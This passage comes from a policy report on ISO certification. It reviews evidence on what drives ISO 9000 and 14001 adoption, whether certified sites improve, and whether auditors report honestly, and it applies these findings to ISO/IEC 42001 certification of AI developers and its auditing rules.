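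In Potoski and Prakash's figures for the end of 2000, domestic conditions also outweighed trade. A two-standard-deviation increase in the strictness of environmental regulation was associated with 142.2 more certified sites, five times the figure for trade. Flexible enforcement, in which regulators are more lenient with firms that report their own violations, was associated with 73.3 more. Strict rules make certification cheaper because a firm that obeys them already has much of the system that certification requires.

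The risk of lawsuits, by contrast, discouraged certification. An ISO 14001 system produces written evidence of spills, near misses and broken rules, which a regulator or campaign group might use in court. In Delmas's survey of American firms that had certified before 1999, 62% said that uncertainty about how regulators would use audit information was an obstacle. Potoski and Prakash measured the risk of litigation by the number of environmental law firms, and found fewer certificates where there were more such firms. Delmas used the same measure and found the same effect above a certain level. This may help explain why the United States had only 4.5% of the world's ISO 14001 certificates in 2000.

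The influences of home institutions and foreign customers can overlap. Japan's trade ministry promoted ISO 14001 so that Japanese companies could keep selling in European markets that might require it. In a regression, the resulting certificates would count as an effect of domestic policy, even though concern about exports prompted the campaign.

### Whether trade caused the certificates

The argument so far has been that trade spreads certification. Clougherty and Grajek (2006), in *The Impact of ISO 9000 Diffusion on Trade and FDI*, examined how certification affects trade and investment, using data that OECD members reported on flows between pairs of countries from 1995 to 2002. They found that ISO 9000 certificates raised exports from developing countries and attracted foreign investment to them, but had no effect in developed ones. They argue that a certificate signals quality and gives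 companies that do business with each other a shared vocabulary. It also makes disputes easier to settle because it records who is responsible for what.

If they are right, some of the correlation in the other studies arises because certification increased trade. Most of the researchers tried to avoid this problem by comparing certificates with the previous year's trade, but a one-year lag is not enough. Suppose a Brazilian parts maker certifies in 1995 and wins a German customer in 1996 as a result, and other Brazilian firms certify in 1997 for unrelated reasons. The exports of 1996 would then appear to explain the certificates of 1997. Neumayer and Perkins reduced the problem by including the previous year's certificates in their model. Older trade data also reduces it. Delmas used export shares from 1995 to 1997, when ISO 14001 was too new to have changed them much.

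Reverse causation weakens the estimates more than the theory. If buyers prefer certified suppliers, firms should sell more after they certify, so buyer pressure would produce Clougherty and Grajek's result. That result also fits Berliner and Prakash's finding that export markets affect certification mainly where buyers have the least reason to trust local enforcement. But reverse causation probably makes some of the effects reported for trade and foreign investment too large.

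Another possibility is that a common cause raised the number of certificates in many countries at once. Export shares change slowly, so over a few years a country's trade-weighted figure rises mainly because its partners get more certificates, and in the 1990s nearly every country was getting more. In Guler and colleagues' model, certificates grow by about 59% a year with only basic controls. When all their variables are included, the unexplained growth falls to about 7%. They credit trade networks with much of the difference, but a multinational that told all its suppliers to certify, wherever they were, could have produced the same pattern. Researchers usually address this problem by estimating a separate effect for each year, which removes anything that influenced all countries equally.

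| Study | Sample | Result for trade | Allowance for worldwide growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guler and colleagues | ISO 9000, 85 countries, 1993–1998 | Strongly positive | One steady trend |
| Neumayer and Perkins | ISO 9000, 130 countries, 1995–2001 | Positive for exports to the EU and Japan | Separate effect for each year |
| Potoski and Prakash | ISO 14001, 59 countries, one year | Positive, but smaller than regulation | None needed for a single year |
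| Delmas | ISO 14001, 67 countries in the strictest model, 1996–2000 | Not clearly different from zero | Separate effect for each year |
| Berliner and Prakash | ISO 14001, 129 countries, 1997–2009 | Positive except where corruption is low | Separate effect for each year in a further check |

The table gives some reason to think that Guler and colleagues' estimate is too high, but trade still has an influence under the stricter method. Separate yearly effects do not remove regional influences. If several governments in South-East Asia promoted a standard together, certificates would rise in countries that trade heavily with one another, even if no buyer had asked for them. Berliner and Prakash controlled for certificates in neighbouring countries and in countries with the same language and found that neither mattered, which makes a regional explanation less likely for ISO 14001.

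All the trade-weighted figures also assume that buyers ask for certificates in markets where many companies hold them, and this measure of demand is open to question. Clougherty and Grajek cite evidence that companies with certified suppliers are no more likely than others to be certified themselves. A car maker can require its suppliers to be certified without being certified itself, and a certified company may never ask this of its suppliers. Measurement errors of this kind would usually make the effect of buyers look smaller than it is.

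All of these regressions use the number of certificates as the outcome. Guler and colleagues state that their claims do not extend to actual quality practices. They raise the possibility of decoupling, in which a firm holds a certificate while its daily work departs from what the certificate describes. The counts also give a small workshop the same weight as a large chemical plant and leave out how much of each site the certificate covers. Researchers do not know how many sites in each country could have certified, so they use the size of the economy instead. The regressions can therefore help predict where certificates will appear, but they do not show whether countries with more certificates are cleaner or better run.

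### Conditions for a repeat in AI

ISO/IEC 42001 is now three years old, about the age of ISO 14001 in late 1999. If it follows the same course, differences between developers' home countries should affect certification more at this stage than differences between their export markets. Delmas's result for ISO 9000 also suggests that firms with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate will be among the first to certify. Countries whose governments credibly commit to strict AI rules should have more certificates than countries whose governments keep changing their plans.

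The American experience with ISO 14001 is a warning for AI certification because several leading frontier developers are American. Lawyers who worry that an AI management system's risk assessments and records could end up in court have the same reason for caution as the factory managers in Delmas's survey. Developers in a country with this legal risk would certify early only if customer demand outweighed the risk or regulators offered some protection for what companies discover about themselves.

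Trade can become the main driver of certification only after a large group of buyers knows the certificate and asks for it. ISO 9000 had such a group in Britain, where about 6,000 firms already held certificates to a national standard, BS 5750, when the international version appeared in 1987. The British government supported certification, and the European Union then wrote ISO 9000 into its rules for the single market. Without a similar starting point, an AI developer could sell most of its services abroad and meet almost no demand for ISO/IEC 42001 certification.

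The buyers would also have to lack better ways of judging a developer. Potoski and Prakash found fewer ISO 14001 certificates in countries with strong international brands. Their explanation is that a well-known company has less need of ISO's reputation. Frontier developers are among the best-known companies in the world. Their smaller competitors, and the many firms that build products on their models, have more to gain from certification.

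In one respect, certification may need less trade pressure to spread in AI than it did in manufacturing. A company with factories in ten countries can certify only the ones that supply customers who require it. A frontier developer usually trains a model once and sells access to it in many countries, so a single large market that insisted on certification could be enough to get the whole company certified. There are also too few frontier developers for researchers to learn much about them from regressions on national totals, so Corbett's approach would suit them better. A researcher could check whether developers certified after particular customers asked, whether they then made the same demand of their data and cloud suppliers, and whether other developers followed without being asked.

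Even if all this happened, frontier-risk practices might not spread with the certificate. None of the cross-country studies measured the scope of the certificates they counted.

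## What certified sites did differently

Suppose customers return 2% of Marlow's helmets and 3% of an uncertified rival's. Marlow's certificate may have caused the difference. Or Marlow may have made better helmets all along, and certified because it knew it would pass the audit easily. The difference between the two firms has two parts:

observed gap = effect of certification + gap that would have existed anyway

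If Marlow's return rate was already 2% before it applied for ISO 9001, certification did not lower it, and the whole gap with its rival would have existed anyway. If the rate was 4%, it has since fallen by two points, but comparing Marlow with its rival shows a difference of only one point.

Firms choose whether to certify, so certified and uncertified firms may differ for reasons other than certification. In some of the American data, worse firms tended to certify, which would make certificates look less useful than they are. Researchers usually suspect the opposite bias, that better firms certify and make certificates look more useful than they are.

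### Breaches of American air law

In the 2005 study that set out their club theory, Potoski and Prakash examined the legal records of 3,709 American sites, all major sources of air pollution. By December 2001, 151 of them (4%) had ISO 14001 certificates. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed each site as out of compliance with clean air law, either for a pollutant or for the procedures in its operating permit. A listing is fairly serious, since it usually follows a formal warning and several further steps.

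Certified sites spent 11.4% of the time out of compliance and uncertified sites 12.5%, a difference of four days a year. The true difference may be smaller, because the paper also reports 11.4% as the average for the whole sample. That is hard to reconcile with a rate of 12.5% at the uncertified sites, which made up 96% of the sample.

Potoski and Prakash's estimate of what certification achieved is about seven times the raw gap, at 7.7 points (standard error 3.4), or by their reckoning about 25 days a year. Their figures fit the equation above as follows:

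−1.1 = −7.7 + 6.6

On this estimate, the certified sites would have been out of compliance about 19% of the time without certification, far more than uncertified sites. Most of the estimated benefit therefore depends on the claim that the sites with compliance problems were the ones that sought certification.

The data partly support this claim. Sites that had broken the rules about half the time in 1995 and 1996 had a predicted 1.8% chance of certifying, compared with 1% for sites that had always complied. Sites that had never complied were as unlikely to certify as those that always had. Heavier polluters and sites with more inspections were also more likely to certify. Potoski and Prakash controlled for past compliance, inspections, fines, size, industry and state policy, and report that certified sites also did better in simpler statistical models.

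Controls cannot account for unrecorded differences between sites, such as a plant manager's attitude to the law, so Potoski and Prakash used a two-step model. They first estimated how likely each site was to certify, then adjusted the comparison of compliance for the unrecorded traits that seemed to lead sites to certify. This works best with a variable that affects certification but is otherwise unrelated to compliance. They chose a site's toxic emissions in 1995 and 1996 because they reasoned that American air rules mostly prescribe equipment and reporting and seldom limit how much a site may emit, so a heavy polluter is not automatically breaking the law.

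That choice is open to doubt because emissions could be directly connected with compliance. A heavy polluter probably has more equipment to maintain and more permit conditions to break, or it may employ more engineers and lawyers to help it comply. The result holds when Potoski and Prakash drop the assumption, but their correction then relies on the unrecorded differences between sites following a bell curve, which nobody can check.

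A site that certified late in 2001 counts as certified for the whole two years, so part of its record predates its certificate. The certificate may also influence the regulators who decide which sites are out of compliance. Potoski and Prakash interviewed nine regulators, who all took it as a sign of some commitment. One, from Wisconsin, called it the "gold standard" among schemes of its type, though he added that very few regulators would pass a certified site without scrutiny. If inspectors gave certified sites a little longer to fix problems, the sites' records would improve without any change in how they operated.

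Potoski and Prakash also suggest that certification helps past offenders most, citing a smaller estimated effect of 6.5 points among sites with perfect records. The two estimates differ by only about a third of the standard error, so this is weak evidence for certifying poor performers.

### The system and the certificate

Thousands of American factories already had an environmental management system before ISO 14001 existed. King and colleagues identified them from the reports that large users of toxic chemicals must file each year with the Environmental Protection Agency. These reports list a factory's waste, any changes that could reduce it, and where the idea for each change came from. If an idea came from an internal audit, for example, or a formal employee suggestion scheme, the researchers counted the factory as having a working system. Of the 7,899 factories in their sample, 3,300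 had one before 1995. By the end of the study, 7% had a certificate.

King and colleagues scored each factory by how much toxic waste it generated compared with what its size and industry would predict. Certified factories scored 0.18 standard deviations worse than the others. Dirtier factories were more likely to have a management system and, among factories that had one, the dirtier were more likely to certify. King and colleagues suggest that these factories had more need for a management system and for a way to show buyers that they were trying to improve.

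King and colleagues measured improvement by comparing each factory with itself in other years, which removes the effect of any lasting trait, such as a careful parent company or an old building. Factories with a working management system improved by 0.08 standard deviations the following year (standard error 0.02). Certification was associated with a further improvement of 0.06 (standard error 0.03). Because the sample was so large, King and colleagues accepted only results that chance would produce less than 1% of the time, and the certification result did not meet that threshold. It would be borderline under the 5% threshold that most social scientists use.

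They warn that this doesn't prove certification has no effect, since most certificates were only a few years old. The margin of error runs from about zero to 0.12, so certification could have helped as much as the management system itself did, or not at all.

The comparison cannot separate the effects of certification from those of other changes made at the same time. For example, a new manager might replace an old production line and apply for a certificate in the same year. The measure of a working system also selects factories that have just reported a way to reduce waste, so some of the later improvement may come from that one change rather than the system that produced it.

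King and colleagues consider their results consistent with those of Potoski and Prakash, who did not separate having a system from having a certificate. If systems reduce pollution and certified sites are more likely to have them, a comparison of certified sites with all others will include the system's effect in the apparent effect of certification. The system's effect is due to certification only if the factory would not have built the system otherwise. For example, a parts maker that set up its system in 1993 to save on waste disposal changed nothing when it certified in 1998 to please Ford. If its competitor had no system until Ford asked for the certificate, everything the system achieved there is an effect of certification.

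King and colleagues call the first parts maker's situation "reverse decoupling", because the company had the management system before it had the certificate. Certification lets buyers know about the system but doesn't change how polluted the river is.

### National pollution and the strictness of the law

Even a real improvement at a certified factory may not reduce total pollution. The factory might close its dirtiest process and buy the parts it used to make from an uncertified supplier in the same country. National pollution totals include both sites. They also partly avoid the selection problem, because if clean factories certify and change nothing, the country gains certificates but its pollution stays the same.

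Potoski and Prakash (2013), in *Do Voluntary Programs Reduce Pollution?*, applied this approach to 138 countries from 1991 to 2005. A 1% increase in ISO 14001 adoption was associated with a fall of about 0.064% in emissions of sulphur dioxide, a gas that comes largely from burning coal and smelting metal. If the same relationship holds for larger changes, a country would emit about 4% less if it doubled its certificates and about 14% less if it increased them tenfold.

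They found no clear relationship for water pollution, which they measured in 72 countries by the oxygen that organic waste uses up as it decays. They had expected a weaker effect on water because air pollution is easier to notice and so gets more attention from regulators and campaigners. Firms that want credit for a certificate therefore have more reason to cut air pollution than water pollution.

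A year later, in *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law*, the same two researchers examined whether domestic law alters the effect. In a panel of 159 countries over the same years, certificates reduced sulphur dioxide where environmental regulation was less strict but had no effect where it was strict. They had no effect on water pollution in either group. One plausible reason is that strict law has already forced factories to make the cheaper cuts, while factories under lax law can still make them when a foreign customer asks for a certificate.

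In 2005, Potoski and Prakash suggested that voluntary schemes might need strict regulation behind them, and they declined to claim that ISO 14001 would still work if the law were weaker. The later finding points the other way, and it also changes how the country counts should be read. Strict regulation was among the best predictors of a large number of certificates in 2000, so certificates seem to have been most common where they did least to reduce air pollution. Demand from foreign buyers led to far fewer certificates in countries with weak enforcement, but those certificates may have mattered more.

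National data shift the question from which firms certify to which countries do. Suppose a government fits filters to its state-owned power stations in the same years that its electronics exporters are collecting certificates. Sulphur dioxide would fall as certificates rose, although the exporters had nothing to do with it. The risk of such a misleading correlation is greater because a few power stations and smelters can produce much of a country's sulphur dioxide, while firms of every kind hold certificates. The 2013 and 2014 studies also cover the same pollutants and years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

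Certification showed no effect under strict law, yet certified sites in America, where the law is strict, showed better compliance. Both findings could be correct if certification there mainly helped firms to follow procedures. A site can return to compliance by filing its reports on time or testing its equipment on schedule, without emitting any less, and a management system is well suited to tracking deadlines.

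### Survival, sales and injuries under ISO 9001

Most research on ISO 9001 has examined whether it pays, but Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, also studied its effects on workers. They matched companies in California that adopted the standard with similar ones that did not, for a sample of nearly 1,000, and tracked both groups over time. The adopters were much less likely to go out of business. Among the survivors, adopters had faster growth in sales, employment and pay. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

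Matching removes differences that were visible before certification, such as size and industry, but not differences in what managers expected. A company may certify because a large new customer requires it, and would have grown anyway. A company running out of money is unlikely to begin a long and expensive certification project. This is a particular problem for the survival figures, because adopters would fail less often even if the standard had no effect.

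The injury result is small, but it is harder to explain away, since few firms would seek a quality certificate because they expected injuries to fall. Any benefit to workers from a quality standard is a by-product, perhaps of more orderly procedures or better training.

Growth in sales is also poor evidence of better conduct because certification can attract buyers even when operations don't improve. Terlaak and King reported in 2006 that American factories grew faster after certifying to ISO 9000, that improvements in their operations did not account for the growth, and that the growth was greater where buyers found it harder to learn about suppliers. This is what the signalling theory predicts. Certified factories presumably take some of the extra sales from uncertified competitors. If so, their advantage will shrink as those competitors certify too.

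*A Review of the Impact of ISO 9000 and ISO 14000 Certifications* (Aba and Badar, 2013) lists studies that found gains, losses and no difference in profits. Corbett, Montes-Sancho and Kirsch found that American companies were performing better than their control groups three years after certifying, although the size and timing of the gain depended on the choice of controls. Martínez-Costa and Martínez-Lorente, however, found lower earnings in the first three years, as operating costs rose and sales did not.

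Aba and Badar complain that many of these studies cover only a few years and lack a proper comparison group. In one study they single out, companies' assets and returns changed significantly in the two years after certification, but the researcher had no uncertified companies to compare them with, so a strong economy could have produced the same figures.

### Certificates without the practice

All these averages combine firms that use their systems every day with firms that get them in order just before an audit. The balance between the two depends partly on customers. Certified firms in China, for example, complied more or less closely with the standard depending on their customers' preferences, how much those customers monitored them and what penalties they expected from them.

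This is rational under the earlier calculation about shirking, in which neglecting the system paid off as long as the chance of discovery was below 60%. A customer that visits the factory raises that chance, and one that would take away three times as much profit as in that example lowers the threshold to 20%. A customer that only asks for a copy of the certificate does neither, so the site has little reason to do more than supply the copy.

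Firms that neglect their ISO 14001 systems seem to get little environmental benefit from them. Ferron Vilchez (2016) reports that Aravind and Christmann found no significant difference in environmental results between firms that had never adopted the standard and certified firms that spent little time or money maintaining and updating their systems. Yin and Schmeidler argue in *Why Do Standardized ISO 14001 Environmental Management Systems Lead to Heterogeneous Environmental Outcomes?* that uneven implementation may explain why research on the standard has produced mixed results, and that most of this research has ignored differences in implementation.

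Simple arithmetic supports them. Let q be the share of certified sites that really run the system and e the improvement at those sites. If the other sites do not improve, then

average effect = q × e

If half the certified sites run the system and cut their waste by 10%, and the other half change nothing, the average cut is 5%. A study with a margin of error of six percentage points would find no significant effect. Another study, of suppliers whose customers check them closely, might find a cut of nearly 10%. The results would appear to conflict even though both studies measured the effect of the same standard accurately.

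Several researchers, including King and colleagues, found no benefit from certification. *Substantive versus Symbolic Implementation of ISO 14001*, a study of Greek firms, attributes this to symbolic adoption. That explanation only partly fits King and colleagues' data, because their certified factories were more likely than others to have a working system, so certification was not generally symbolic. The weak result could also be due to systems that predated the certificates, or to the short time since certification.

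The Greek study also proposes that outside pressure affects how far a firm makes the standard part of its daily work, but the relationship may not be linear. Doubling the number of customers who ask for a certificate may therefore do less than persuading a few of them to check the practices behind it.

Research on implementation also has a selection problem. Firms that maintain their management systems well probably also maintain their machinery and train their staff, and might pollute less even without a standard. A gap between diligent and careless certified firms therefore shows that a neglected certificate is worth little, but not how much a careless firm would improve if it took its system seriously.

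### Which changes to expect

The evidence for a change is stronger the closer that change is to what an auditor examines. Certified American factories were more likely to have a working management system, and they probably followed the procedures required by clean-air law more reliably. The evidence that certification reduced emissions is weaker and applies mainly to sulphur dioxide in countries with lax rules. The cross-national research found no effect on water pollution.

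Audits may still be necessary for certification to have any effect. Potoski and Prakash point to Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's own programme, which also asked members to adopt environmental management practices but did not appear to reduce their emissions. The managers and regulators they interviewed repeatedly said that ISO 14001's outside audits discouraged firms from shirking. However, the difference between the two programmes could have many causes, and none of these studies compared factories with strict and lenient auditors.

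For an AI developer, the most likely early effects of ISO/IEC 42001 are also procedural, such as named people responsible for risk assessments and records that someone keeps up to date. Further effects would probably appear first where customers can see a failure and trace it. Better tests for dangerous capabilities are less likely to appear early, since a customer could use a model for years without learning that its tests were weak.

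Weak law would leave more room for a certificate to improve dangerous-capability tests, as it did for sulphur dioxide, but only if someone outside the developer paid attention to the tests. It is also harder to tell what a certificate changed at frontier developers, because Anthropic and OpenAI had safety frameworks before either could have held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. If an auditor later finds a working process for these tests at such a company, it may be another case of reverse decoupling.

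A researcher could separate the two only with records from before certification, preferably kept by someone other than the developer. King and colleagues had annual waste reports that American law required factories to file, which gave the same measurements for certified and uncertified sites. A comparable study of AI would need dated evidence of which tests each developer ran, how thorough they were and whether the results ever delayed a release.

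## Whether auditors report what they find

Certification can change a firm only if the auditor notices problems and reports them, even at the risk of losing a paying client. In 2012, auditors certified a factory in Pakistan to SA8000, a private standard for working conditions. Weeks later a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some trapped by locked exits and barred windows, which the standard forbids. The auditors may have missed the hazards or left them out of the report, or the managers may have locked the exits after the visit. Two large studies help distinguish these possibilities, although neither concerns ISO certificates.

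### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit, which is separate from ISO certification. Each plant hires a private auditor, who measures its air and water pollution on three visits and reports the results to the state regulator. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested whether auditors would report more accurately if the plants no longer chose or paid them.

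Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for the existing audits, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the sample, cost an estimated 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. The 240 control plants kept hiring their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of these auditors' readings, usually about ten days after the audit. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy, as measured by the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

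Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of control plants. The auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, with 73% at between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges' readings put only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit.

Across all pollutants, auditors in the control group reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the back-checks found it. The new arrangements cut this gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked in both groups at the same time were less likely to report compliance at plants that had not hired them, so the improvement did not come from giving the treated plants more honest auditors.

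Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the treated plants than at the control plants. The drop was mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. A few very dirty control plants account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants, so the worst polluters had good reason to fear an accurate report.

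The treated plants got all the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but there was no randomly chosen comparison group without it. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depended on one another. With back-checks alone, for example, an auditor known for leniency would still attract plants looking for a favourable report.

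Two differences affect how these results apply to ISO certificates. False reports are harder to prove in ISO audits, because two honest auditors may disagree about whether a risk assessment is adequate, whereas a college can repeat a pollution reading. An ISO client also risks losing only its certificate, while a Gujarati plant could lose its electricity, so the client has less reason to press for a false report but also less reason to improve after an honest one.

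### Audits of supplier factories

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016), which recounts the Pakistani case, examines 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company carried out the audits between 2004 and 2009. Its auditors checked whether suppliers followed their buyers' codes of conduct on matters such as child labour, working hours and fire safety, and reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

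Nobody repeated these audits, so the true number of violations is unknown. The researchers therefore compared audits of the same factory by different teams, adjusting for factories' tendency to improve from one audit to the next. The company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, which makes it less likely that certain kinds of auditor were sent to worse factories.

| Feature of the audit | Violations reported |
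|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The team was all women, compared with all men | 6% more |
| The team was mixed, compared with all men | 7% more |
| The best-trained member had taken one more auditing course | 2% more |
| A member had a graduate degree | No clear difference |

More experienced teams also reported more violations, though each additional year of experience added less. Several of these results seem to reflect what auditors could find as well as what they were willing to report. For instance, auditors told the researchers that factory workers, who were mostly women, spoke more openly to other women. The data cannot confirm that this caused the difference between teams.

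The effect of who pays is small compared with the false reporting in Gujarat. In this market, buyers nearly always decided which factories to audit and whether the supplier would pay, so a supplier that paid probably had little chance to look for a lenient auditor. A Gujarati plant could choose its auditor as well as pay it. This suggests that who chooses the auditor matters more than who pays, but the two studies measured different things in different industries.

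*Monitoring the Monitors* (2014) is an earlier version of the study. Its summary on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance recommends rotating auditors so that long-term clients do not capture them. Rotation alone is unlikely to be enough. Gujarat already barred audit firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and their reports were still unreliable.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds for AI auditors

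In July 2025, ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, which tightens the general rules for certification bodies when they audit against ISO/IEC 42001. The most detailed additions concern competence. Each auditor needs at least four years' full-time work in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI, as well as 24 hours of audit training and recent experience of auditing management systems. A team leader must normally have taken part in at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Because few people had done so when the rules appeared, three information-security audits count instead until the end of 2027.

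An audit team must also know about risk assessment, data quality, bias and the law on AI. The list does not include tests for dangerous capabilities. A certification body has to set further requirements for the technology and uses within a client's scope, so it could demand expertise in such tests when the client is a frontier developer. Without that expertise, an auditor could confirm that the developer had run its tests on schedule but could not judge whether they were any good.

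To protect impartiality, ISO already bans certification bodies from consulting for their clients. For ISO/IEC 42001 clients, it extends the ban to advice on information security, data protection and risk management. A certification body also may not carry out a client's internal audits under another name or outsource the certification audit to another organisation. It must carry insurance or equivalent cover in proportion to its clients' turnover, which could make a careless audit of a large developer expensive.

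The standard also limits how far certification bodies can compete by doing less work, because a binding annex sets out how to calculate audit time. In the final draft from ISO (2025), the calculation starts from the number of people involved in the AI life cycle, which the certification body then adjusts for other factors. People who work on AI part-time count as a fraction of a full-time employee, according to *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, a guide by the certification body Sensiba. Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* puts the yearly surveillance audit at two to five days or more, a third of the time for the initial audit. The initial audit would therefore take roughly 6 to 15 days or more.

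A minimum audit time addresses one weakness of the Gujarat market, which was that the usual price of an audit did not cover the cost of the measurements. But the minimum depends on the number of staff, which is a poor guide to catastrophic risk. A few hundred people can train a model with dangerous capabilities, while a bank may employ thousands to run ordinary credit-scoring software. The developer's audit would be long enough only if the adjustments to audit time made up for its small staff.

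Before the audit, the client must say whether it will withhold anything as confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the certification body cannot audit the system properly without that material, it must not proceed until the client grants access. This rule could matter a great deal at a frontier developer, which has commercial and security reasons to keep its models and test results secret. The rule is hard to enforce because the certification body decides whether it needs the material, and it would like to keep the client.

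NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation body, lists the new rules alongside the general ones. It includes a duty to ensure that the client's scope covers all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. The certificate must identify the version of the client's statement of applicability, which lists the controls the client has adopted or left out. A buyer can therefore ask for the right version, but the certificate need not reproduce the statement. The certificate must also state that it does not authorise the labelling of products.

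### When accreditation began

ANAB, the American accreditation body, began its ISO/IEC 42001 programme in January 2024, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 42001*. The standard had appeared a month earlier. The same undated article reports that 15 certification bodies had applied and that a few were nearing the end of the process. Corporate Compliance Insights later carried an announcement by Schellman, a firm in Florida, that it was the first body to receive ANAB's accreditation for the standard.

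Britain's UKAS took longer. BSI, the British standards organisation, announced on 25 November 2025 that it was the first body UKAS had accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. In ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025), BSI also reports holding accreditation from RvA, the Dutch accreditation body, but does not claim to have been the first to receive it, though the headline could suggest so. DNV had already announced its own RvA accreditation, calling itself "one of the first" bodies worldwide to have one.

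Most of the competing claims are compatible because they refer to different accreditors. Schellman claims to be the first body accredited by ANAB, and BSI the first accredited by UKAS. BSI (2026) also claims to be the first accredited by ANAB, UKAS and RvA, after ANAB approved it in March. DEKRA announced its ANAB accreditation in November 2025, in *New Certification Provides Independent Proof of Responsible AI Governance* (2025), and DQS (2026) announced its own the following February. All these dates and firsts come from the certification bodies' own announcements, and the order at RvA remains unsettled. ANAB's programme page, *ISO/IEC 42001*, lists its requirements but not when it approved each body, so the approvals may be somewhat earlier than the announcements.

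Some certification bodies almost certainly issued ISO/IEC 42001 certificates before they were accredited, because accreditation is voluntary and accreditors normally watch a body carry out an audit before approving it. If BSI's claim is right, no ISO/IEC 42001 certificate was backed by UKAS accreditation until nearly two years after the standard was published. Any body that ANAB or RvA accredited before July 2025 was approved before ISO/IEC 42006 was in force. A buyer looking at an early certificate should therefore check when the issuer was accredited and whether the certified organization has since been audited under ISO/IEC 42006.

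### Reputation and accreditation as discipline

Certification bodies can reasonably answer the charge that they depend too much on their clients by pointing to their financial interest in a good reputation. They sell certificates year after year, and firms pay for them because buyers trust the issuer's name. A body that certified careless firms could lose that trust, its accreditation, and far more income than any one client provides.

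The strength of this reply depends on the chance of being caught. Let g be the profit from keeping a client that would leave after an honest audit, p the chance that someone detects a lenient one, and L what the certification body would then lose. Leniency pays if

g > p × L

Suppose keeping a client is worth $50,000 in profit to a certification body, and losing its accreditation would cost it $10 million. Even a 1% chance of losing accreditation would cost $100,000 on average, so the body would be better off reporting what it finds. But if the accreditor usually responds to a weak audit by ordering corrections that cost $20,000, the body would make more money by being lenient, even if it were certain to be caught.

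Gujarat is a test of the reply because its ordinary audit market already had a form of accreditation. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years, and it could remove auditors who filed false reports. But the regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use and gave them little more than a formal review, so auditors had little to fear. Repeat business added to the incentive to be lenient, because the repeat customers were the plants and a reputation for leniency could attract more of them. Short and colleagues cite other research in which auditors were laxer when they faced more competition or had lucrative opportunities to sell a client other services.

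The rules for AI certification remove some of those opportunities by banning consultancy, but a certification body can still sell the same client ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 27001 certificates and combine the audits. If it could lose all three contracts over a strict AI audit, g is larger than the profit on the AI certificate alone.

The large certification bodies have more to lose than a small audit firm in Gujarat. DNV and BSI certify firms to many standards around the world, and a scandal over one AI certificate could damage the rest of their business. That risk should deter obvious failures, such as certifying a developer that had never audited itself, because an accreditor can find these in the files. It is a weaker deterrent to accepting poor tests or an incomplete list of risks, which an accreditor may not recognise and buyers will not usually see.

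| Feature that may have helped | In ISO/IEC 42001 certification |
|---|---|
| Someone other than the client assigns the auditor | No |
| The auditor's pay comes from a central fund | No, the client pays |
| Independent experts repeat some of the work unannounced | Not required |
| Accurate auditors earn more | Not required |
| Auditors have enough time to do the work | Partly, through the rules on audit time |
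| Auditors have specific training | Yes |
| New auditors replace familiar ones | The impartiality rules set no time limit |
| Teams include women | No rule |

The AI scheme is strongest on training and weakest on the incentives that the Gujarat experiment changed. Accreditors do check on certification bodies, but unlike the back-checks, their visits require advance agreement. The general rules that NABCB reproduces require the certification body and its client to agree beforehand to the presence of any observer, including an accreditor's staff, so auditors can know when an accreditor is watching and have reason to be thorough that day.

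In a closer equivalent, the accreditor would pick a sample of finished audits and send a second team without warning the original auditors. That team could interview the same staff and review the same records. If a frontier developer's certification covered dangerous-capability tests, the team could also rerun some of them and compare the results with those the original auditors had accepted.

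## How far ISO/IEC 42001 has spread

ISO's yearly survey of certificates, the usual source for such figures, does not yet cover ISO/IEC 42001. The latest year in IAF CertSearch's *ISO Survey* is 2024, and GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) lists that year's totals for 16 standards, but ISO/IEC 42001 is not among them. There is therefore no official world total, and no breakdown by country or industry.

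The totals in circulation come from companies with a commercial interest. The consultancy BCG (2026) said in January that it was among the first 100 organisations worldwide to get a certificate. ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, put the total below 500 in early 2026. In October the Malaysian technology company Aventra claimed to be one of fewer than 400 holders, in a press release carried by LiveNews.co.nz as *Among the Giants* (2026). None of them gives a source. The last two figures could both be true only if the total had stayed below 400 until October, even as new certification bodies kept entering the market. More likely, at least one of the companies was repeating an old estimate. BSI (2026), which issues the certificates, wrote in April only that a "small number" of organisations had one.

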